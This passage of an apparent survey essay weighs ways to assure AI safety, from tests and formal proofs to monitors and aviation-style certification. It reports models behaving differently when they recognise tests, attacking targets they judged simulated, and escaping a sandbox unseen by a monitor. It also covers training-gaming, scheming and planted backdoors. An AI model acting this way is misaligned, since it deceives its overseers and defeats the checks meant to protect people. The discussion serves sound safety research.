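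A model's belief that it is being tested doesn't always excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

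Test awareness could make testing much less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in every 1,000 real uses, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of tests. Only about 400 of 10,000 tests can then reveal the problem, and there is a 67% chance that none of them will. Without test awareness, the chance that all 10,000 tests would miss the problem would be about 1 in 22,000.

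A proof from the weights avoids this problem because it doesn't require running the model in a test. It could aim to show that the model acts the same way whether or not its input contains signs of a test. VNN-LIB 2.0 can compare two runs of one network, so it could express a narrow version of this property, in which one fixed sentence is added to a prompt. A general version would need a definition of "signs of a test", which is no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian". No such proof exists for a model of this size, even for a single sentence.

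### Training-gaming

Developers can add training tasks that penalise the bad behaviour they find. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that this can't rule out training-gaming, in which a model pursues whatever behaviour training is most likely to reinforce. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Behavioural training changes a model according to what it does on training tasks.
2. A model that shares its developers' aims and a capable model that is only gaming the training can do the same things on those tasks.
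3. Training then rewards both equally, so it can't favour the model that shares the developers' aims.
4. The two may act very differently once misbehaviour would go unpunished.

Extra penalties may therefore teach a model to avoid being caught. Christiano is even more worried about a model that acquires ambitious long-term goals. If its goal were to be deployed as widely as possible, it would try to look well aligned in every evaluation, and training would reinforce that behaviour.

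The argument doesn't establish that training will produce such a model. Networks might tend to generalise as developers intend, and many researchers are trying to make this more likely. Christiano agrees that it is unclear whether more training of the current kind would make models robustly seek reward, and he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

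A prediction from the weights could distinguish the two models in the argument, because it can cover situations that never occur in training. It would only need to predict what the model does when misbehaviour would go unpunished, not identify the model's motives. This requires a bound or an accurate estimate for inputs outside the training set, as well as a formal description of those inputs and of the harm. Nobody has any of these for large trained models.

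### Evidence that others can check

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For today's most capable models, much of the evidence consists of developers' tests and judgements, which outsiders can't easily repeat. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

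The conclusions also rest on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments. Anthropic says the recent security incidents made it less certain. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but a reader has no procedure for deriving either rating.

Regulators could check a certificate for themselves. If the weights were secret, a cryptographic proof could in principle show that a checker had accepted the certificate. Certificates exist for ordinary programs and small networks, but not for claims that a large language model is safe.

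Even a perfect certificate supports only part of a safety case. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows cables and pipes. Its engineers split the goal of following a pipe without collisions into smaller claims, and dealt separately with faults, battery power and monitoring. They applied formal verification to the networks that interpret sonar images and to parts of the control loop. No theorem about the sonar networks can show that the battery will last or that the vehicle can cope with a strong current.

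### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators already require safety levels that testing alone can't establish. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing, ten thousand aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 34 years without one such failure. For conventional software, manufacturers instead follow a strict development process in which they trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the individual weights in a neural network.

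Regulators are still working out what to require instead. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed general guidance on trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been drafting a standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. In December 2024 they published a joint taxonomy of AI in aeronautics, which *Science of Safe AI* lists.

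Formal proofs could be useful evidence for a component like ACAS Xu, whose rules engineers can write down. A network that detects runways in camera images has the same specification problem as a pedestrian detector.

### Training on predicted behaviour

Ordinary training estimates a model's average loss, a measure of how badly it performs, from sampled examples. Suppose ordinary errors add an average of one unit of loss per reply, and a catastrophe that happens once in a billion replies adds ten billion units. The catastrophe then accounts for 10 of the 11 units of expected loss per reply. But a training run with 100 million replies has about a 90% chance of never producing the catastrophe, and if it never does, training does nothing to prevent it.

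The Alignment Research Center proposes to replace the sampled loss with a mechanistic estimate, which could include the catastrophe even if it never happened during training. In a simple version, its researchers trained one network to imitate another of a different width by reducing an estimate of the difference between their outputs. The method worked but was no better than ordinary training. Applying it to a language model would require estimates that stay accurate while training reduces them.

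Certified training already uses predicted behaviour in a limited way, because it penalises a proved bound instead of a sampled loss. Training can make a mechanistic estimate falsely low, but not a sound bound. However, certified training lowers accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 results showed, and current bounds are far too loose for a language model.

### Assuring the component or the system

Many engineers would reply that people trust bridges and aircraft engines without a theorem about every part, because statistics, safety margins and backups make up for uncertainty. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two perspectives that help to judge this reply.

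From the *dependability* perspective, the people who build and assess a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. Neural networks don't meet this standard, so something else has to keep the system safe. From the *trustworthiness* perspective, developers can gain some assurance about the network itself by testing, analysing or restricting it. Bloomfield and Rushby see value in both but focus on dependability.

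Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is a self-driving car whose driving system depends on neural networks. A simple emergency brake with its own radar can prevent forward collisions on highways below a certain speed, and engineers can assure the brake for that limited purpose without understanding the networks. However, it may brake hard unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding an intermediate safety system, which might change lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, so that the emergency brake is needed less often.

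Backups can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If two systems fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million. Testers could support each system's rate with about 3,000 runs, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take three million. But if the second system fails in a tenth of the cases where the first one does, both fail once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but note that the benefit is hard to demonstrate or measure in a particular case.

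Independence is especially doubtful when one AI model monitors another, since both may have similar blind spots and the monitored model may try to avoid detection. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions,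 so monitoring remains useful.

Guards also work best when engineers know the hazards in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers of a general-purpose language model don't know all the settings in which people will use it. A radar can detect an obstacle, but no comparable instrument detects misleading advice or subtly sabotaged research. For harms like these, a guarantee about the model would add something a guard can't provide. For a machine with a few well-understood hazards, assuring the whole system is usually more practical than seeking such a guarantee.

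### Partial understanding

Some interpretability researchers doubt that safety requires a complete account of a network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had moved away from fully reverse-engineering networks. They preferred to work directly on safety problems in real models and to judge methods by their results on measurable tasks. A simple method that detects when a model is lying is useful even if most of the network is not understood.

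Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers were making progress towards simple and faithful accounts of how networks work. He argued that such understanding is most valuable when outward behaviour isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, for example when a model may be scheming.

Less ambitious interpretability can reveal misalignment or help developers adjust training, but Christiano objects that they may have no good remedy for what they find. The exception would be methods strong enough to train against, meaning that they keep working while training rewards a model for passing them. Christiano considers research on such methods very similar to ARC's.

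Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 show the value and limits of partial understanding. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs of test awareness inside the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, the evidence connected this awareness to a specific choice the model made. Anthropic could not have learned this from the replies alone. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

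Partial understanding can therefore be enough to find a problem, but showing that no problem remains would require an account of everything in the network that could cause one.

### Changed inputs and changed weights

A guarantee about one set of inputs may not apply when the inputs change. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude had a real connection. A proof that assumed this isolation would have been correct but wouldn't have applied. Developers also update their models often, and new weights need either a new proof or a proof that the change doesn't affect the guarantee.

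Neither test results nor a worst-case proof can guarantee behaviour on inputs they don't cover, but a proof applies to a precisely defined set of inputs. For a network with five measured inputs, a monitor can check whether the current values lie in the proved range. Defining a useful range for a chatbot, and then keeping conversations inside it, is much harder.

Christiano hopes that explanations will also help with new inputs, because someone who knows why a model is accurate could predict when it will stop being accurate. For instance, a model that answers truthfully only because it detects that it is in training may stop doing so after release.

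### Planted faults

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect. In some cases, this holds even with full access to the weights.

A sound verifier will never approve a network whose planted fault violates the specification. But where access to the weights doesn't help detect the fault, an efficient verifier would have to return "unknown" for nearly all the corresponding clean networks, because approving many of them would distinguish them from the faulty ones.

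The theorem concerns people who have only the finished network, so it doesn't rule out certificates. A buyer could require the supplier to provide a proof. A dishonest supplier couldn't produce a valid one, but an honest supplier might also fail to find one.

### False confidence

A "verified" system may still be unsafe in some respects, though people may assume otherwise. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for the arm, checked its design with a program verifier, and monitored it while it ran. Some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation were problematic on physical hardware.

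This is a reason to publish the specification and assumptions with every proof and to keep testing the real system. It isn't a good reason to rely on tests alone, because they can also create false confidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four models and found no confirmed case of any of them sabotaging safety research. That is useful evidence about the situations tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the models never sabotage such research.

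### What each guarantee covers

| Type of guarantee | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without a failure | With 95% confidence, failure rates above about 3/n on similar inputs | Rarer failures, other inputs and models that recognise tests |
| Worst-case proof from the weights | Every violation of the specification within the stated set of inputs | Inputs outside the set, harms the specification omits and any rounding it ignores |
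| Average-case bound from the weights | A failure rate above the bound on the stated distribution | Which inputs fail, deliberate attacks and changes in the distribution |
| Mechanistic estimate | Nothing with certainty, though it may warn of failures too rare to sample | Errors in the estimate, especially after training against it |
| Proof about a surrogate | Violations by the surrogate, if it replaces the network | The original network's behaviour, unless someone also proves that the two agree closely enough |
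| Proof about each output or action | Outputs and actions that break the specification | Errors in the world model and harms the specification omits |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | With overwhelming probability, a reply from a model other than the promised one | Whether the reply is true or harmless |
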